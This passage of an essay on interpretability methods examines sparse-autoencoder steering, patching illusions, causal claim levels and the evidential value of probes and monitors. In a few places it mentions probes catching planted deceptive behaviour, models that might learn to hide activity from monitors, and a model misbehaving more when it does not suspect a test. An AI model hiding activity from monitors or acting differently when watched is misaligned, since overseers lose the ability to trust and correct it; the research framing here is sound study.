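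In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion was too broad because some explanations that everyone would want to accept also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. Che and Li add that the illusion arises inside MLP blocks, where some combinations of neurons have no effect on the block's output. They also note that Makelov and colleagues thought the residual stream was less prone to it. Both sides accept that a patch can change the output, but they disagree about how often patching misleads.

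### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge and colleagues tested how reliably steering works on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B, using public sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. They first reproduced the kind of result Anthropic had reported. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When they increased it, the drink the model named as its favourite changed from a margarita to coffee. When they decreased it, the model did not mention coffee in completing a sentence about a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts.

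Other features fit their labels less well. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of the "coffin" it had used without steering. The feature seemed to track the letters "coff". A "Morocco" feature likewise responded to "morsel" and "morals". The funeral sentence showed that the coffee label was wrong, but suppressing the same feature in a text about breakfast would have seemed to confirm it.

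The strength of the steering also mattered. The researchers increased a tennis feature and asked the model to continue "My favorite sport is". The model chose baseball without steering, soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. Steering with a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three different strengths. A feature for coffee's effects on health led the model to mention coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at strengths 6 and 8, and its grammar had begun to deteriorate by strength 8.

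These are hand-picked examples, and Ronge and colleagues admit that they lacked the resources to test a representative sample, so we can't use the examples to estimate how many features are mislabelled. But the examples do show that a successful demonstration may depend on the prompt and strength someone chose, which is a problem for pragmatists too. A demonstration could specify both in advance, as a drug trial specifies the dose.

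### What each kind of experiment can show

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims with a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using refusal as an example.

| Kind of claim | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Researchers can read refusal from this layer |
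| Intervention | Does changing the activations make refusal more or less common? | Changes here affect refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | Would a particular change have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered? | The change would have worked in that case |

Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself support the claims further down the table. A probe shows only that a direction is associated with refusal. Steering along the direction tests the effect of changing it, and Joshi and colleagues say that this identifies a "control handle". The claim that the model represents refusal along that direction needs more evidence, because it means that the direction is a variable in the model's own computation. The direction might mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

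In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes". The study does not show that those findings are false, and researchers may use some of the verbs only by convention.

Counterfactual claims seem easier to test in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt twice, while a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have done without the drug. But the researcher still has to decide what else to hold fixed. In the earlier network, nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. When the input is 1, removing A doesn't change the output, because B is still 1. If the researcher also holds B at zero, removing A does change the output. Whether the network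 needed A depends on which comparison the researcher means, and rerunning the network won't settle which one to use.

### Keeping a feature within its natural range

Che and Li's experiments distinguish between controlling a model through a feature and the model's own use of that feature. They studied a published finding about how the small model Gemma 2 2B-IT handles questions on films, songs, cities and basketball players. Ferrando and colleagues had found an autoencoder feature that was more active for names the model had no information about. Steering with this feature made the model respond that it didn't know the answer, which Che and Li call knowledge abstention. This seemed to show that the model uses the feature to determine when to abstain.

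The researchers first reproduced the effect, using steering to raise abstention from 33 to 79 per cent on 400 questions about unknown names. But the vector they added was about twice as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, their sum points within 27 degrees of the added vector, so the later layers receive mostly what the researchers added.

Che and Li then changed the feature only at the last token of the name, in 400 new questions. They set it either to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile, or to the far higher value that the published steering produces. The natural value raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points (uncertainty range −1.2 to 4.2), and the extreme value raised it by 12 points. The fair comparison is between these two figures, because the run that reached 79 per cent changed more tokens.

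A small effect might only mean that changes within the natural range never do much. To check this, Che and Li included a positive control in which they set a refusal direction to its average value on prompts that the model refuses. Refusals rose by 29 points on 100 new prompts, so their method could detect an effect of natural values when there was one.

They also tested a feature for known names. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when they used the rare alias "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common-name question into the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, so the copied activation contained the relevant information. Copying only the known-name feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points, so this feature alone did not account for the recovery.

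Three further measurements compare a feature's effect with the natural difference in behaviour between two inputs. Installation copies the feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that doesn't:

installation = change in behaviour after copying / natural difference in behaviour

A score of 1 means that the copied value reproduces the whole difference. In a removal test, the researchers copy the value the other way and measure how much of the behaviour disappears. In a rescue test, they disrupt both the feature and the behaviour by changing an earlier layer, then restore only the feature and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

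| Feature or direction | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for singular and plural verbs, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction from known to unknown names, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction from known to unknown names, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Published feature for unknown names, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Published feature for known names, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

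The verb features that Marks and colleagues had identified did well on all three measures, even with nouns they had not used to find the features. The two published features for names did poorly, and none of their four scores was clearly different from zero.

The two directions in the middle of the table come from subtracting average activations, without an autoencoder. Llama abstained about 45 points more often on unknown names than on known ones. Installing the direction's value from an unknown name raised abstention by about 40 points, but removing it lowered abstention by only about 3. The direction was therefore nearly sufficient to produce the behaviour but hardly necessary at that token. Other parts of the network may have carried the same information or compensated for its removal. Gemma showed the reverse pattern, so a researcher who ran only one of these experiments would have reached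 the wrong conclusion about one of the models.

The results also depend on how a value is written into the network. For the verb features, one method came much closer than the other to the values that the autoencoder would compute, but it reduced installation from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers receive the residual stream, not the autoencoder's description of it, so a change that looks more accurate when measured with the autoencoder can be less faithful to the network.

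Che and Li's results show that the unknown-name feature's impressive effect under steering was poor evidence that the model uses it. The feature could still be meaningful, because one that does little alone might matter in combination with others. Che and Li also tested only a few features in three fairly small models.

### Probes and autoencoders at work

Pragmatists can accept all this and still use the tools. A probe that checks for malicious requests, for example, adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers needs about 4,096 multiplications per token, whereas a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion. Probes may also detect behaviour that isn't evident from the output. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which activations revealed deceptive behaviour that researchers had planted and standard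 tests had missed.

A monitor's usefulness depends on its error rates. Suppose 100 in a million conversations are dangerous, and a probe catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 dangerous conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. The probe could be worth using if a slower, more accurate system checks every flagged conversation, but its flags alone would be a poor basis for banning users. This calculation is the same whether the probe represents "malice", some typical wording or a mixture of the two.

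The difference between controlling a model and interpreting it correctly matters when conditions change. A probe that tracks wording may fail when attackers write in new slang, and Barez and colleagues note that such tools fail silently. For example, a steering vector that has stopped working doesn't raise an error. They also warn that models might learn to hide suspicious activity from a monitor. An accurate interpretation would help engineers predict these failures, whereas a record of past success only shows how the tool performed on past cases.

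Sparse autoencoders have a mixed record on practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues had expected a probe built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget chosen material, and they did not beat simple steering vectors at suppressing evaluation awareness. Che and Li cite a benchmark on which steering with autoencoders may do worse than prompting the model. The probe result is evidence about interpretation as well as usefulness, because we might expect the features to work on new data if they were the network's own concepts. But the autoencoders may also have captured real concepts badly.

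When researchers already know what they are looking for, Nanda and colleagues recommend collecting examples and training a probe or making a steering vector. Autoencoders are better for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as signs that a model is planning ahead or the features for known and unknown names. Auditors used them this way in the blind audit of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation.

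A feature is useful for discovery if it suggests a hypothesis worth testing by other means, even if it is the wrong unit or has the wrong label. Ferrando and colleagues' features, for example, separate known from unknown names fairly well. They pointed to a distinction that does affect the model's behaviour, even though Che and Li found little sign that the model relies on those features.

Pragmatism is hardest to apply to questions with no known answer, where interpretability might matter most. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes that companies use these tools on such questions, including whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. Because nobody can measure success directly there, the paper favours proxy tasks with known answers, but says that a proxy is only as good as its overlap with the cases people care about. Joshi and colleagues similarly object that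 success on a proxy is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. To rule those out, a pragmatist still has to ask what is happening inside the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests using interpretability to find out whether good scores reflect a general ability or tricks that work only on particular tasks.

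### When success supports the interpretation

A success supports an interpretation only if it was less likely on the rival interpretations. Suppose the feature that responded to "coffin" means either coffee or the letters "coff", and that on either hypothesis, suppressing it has a 90 per cent chance of removing coffee from a text about breakfast. Seeing coffee disappear then does not change the odds between the hypotheses. Now suppose that suppressing the feature has a 5 per cent chance of making the model avoid "coffin" in a text about a funeral if the feature means coffee, and a 90 per cent chance if it means the letters. Seeing the model avoid the word multiplies the odds in favour of the letters by 18. Both experiments are successes for anyone who wants to suppress the word "coffee", but only the second gives much evidence about the feature's meaning.

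Researchers have reason to trust a tool, by contrast, when it has worked repeatedly on cases like those they will use it for, whichever hypothesis is true. The evaluation-awareness vector clearly changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved. But to treat 8 per cent as the model's rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, researchers also have to rule out that pushing it along this vector simply made it less careful. One way to check is to push equally hard along unrelated directions.

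This suggests a stricter standard for using control as evidence of what a feature means. The researcher should keep the feature within the range it reaches on ordinary inputs, and include a positive control, an intervention already known to work, so that a weak result is informative. Larger changes to the feature are still useful for engineering, but they don't show what the model does without intervention.

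The effect also has to be specific. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". Suppressing it removed advice about protective glasses from a text on chemistry, as the label predicts, but also removed the word "exposure" from a text on photography. A specificity test needs cases in which the behaviour should change and related cases in which it shouldn't. Checking that the model's general abilities survive isn't enough because, as Ronge and colleagues point out, a feature that does almost nothing would pass.

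Researchers should make their predictions in advance, because steering offers so many choices that one of them may give the predicted result by luck. If each steering strength had a 10 per cent chance of producing a mention of tennis by luck, someone who tried ten strengths would have about a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Che and Li avoided this problem by fixing the features, tokens and measures on one set of data before testing them on another. A prediction is also more convincing if the result would be surprising without the interpretation. The funeral result, for example, would have surprised anyone who thought the feature meant coffee.

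Finally, the researcher has to push the activations equally hard along rival directions and compare the effects. The rivals should include random directions, a simple difference between average activations, and neighbouring features with similar labels. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee-related features in layer 18 alone, and could not tell them apart by testing each with words chosen to fit its description. If several rivals have the same effect, the experiment shows that this part of the activation space matters for coffee, but not that any one feature is the model's concept of coffee.

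The verb features come closer to meeting this standard than the other cases here. They worked at natural values, on new nouns and in both directions. But even an explanation that survives careful testing may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, a structure that generalises addition. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm the networks were using. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that covered both.
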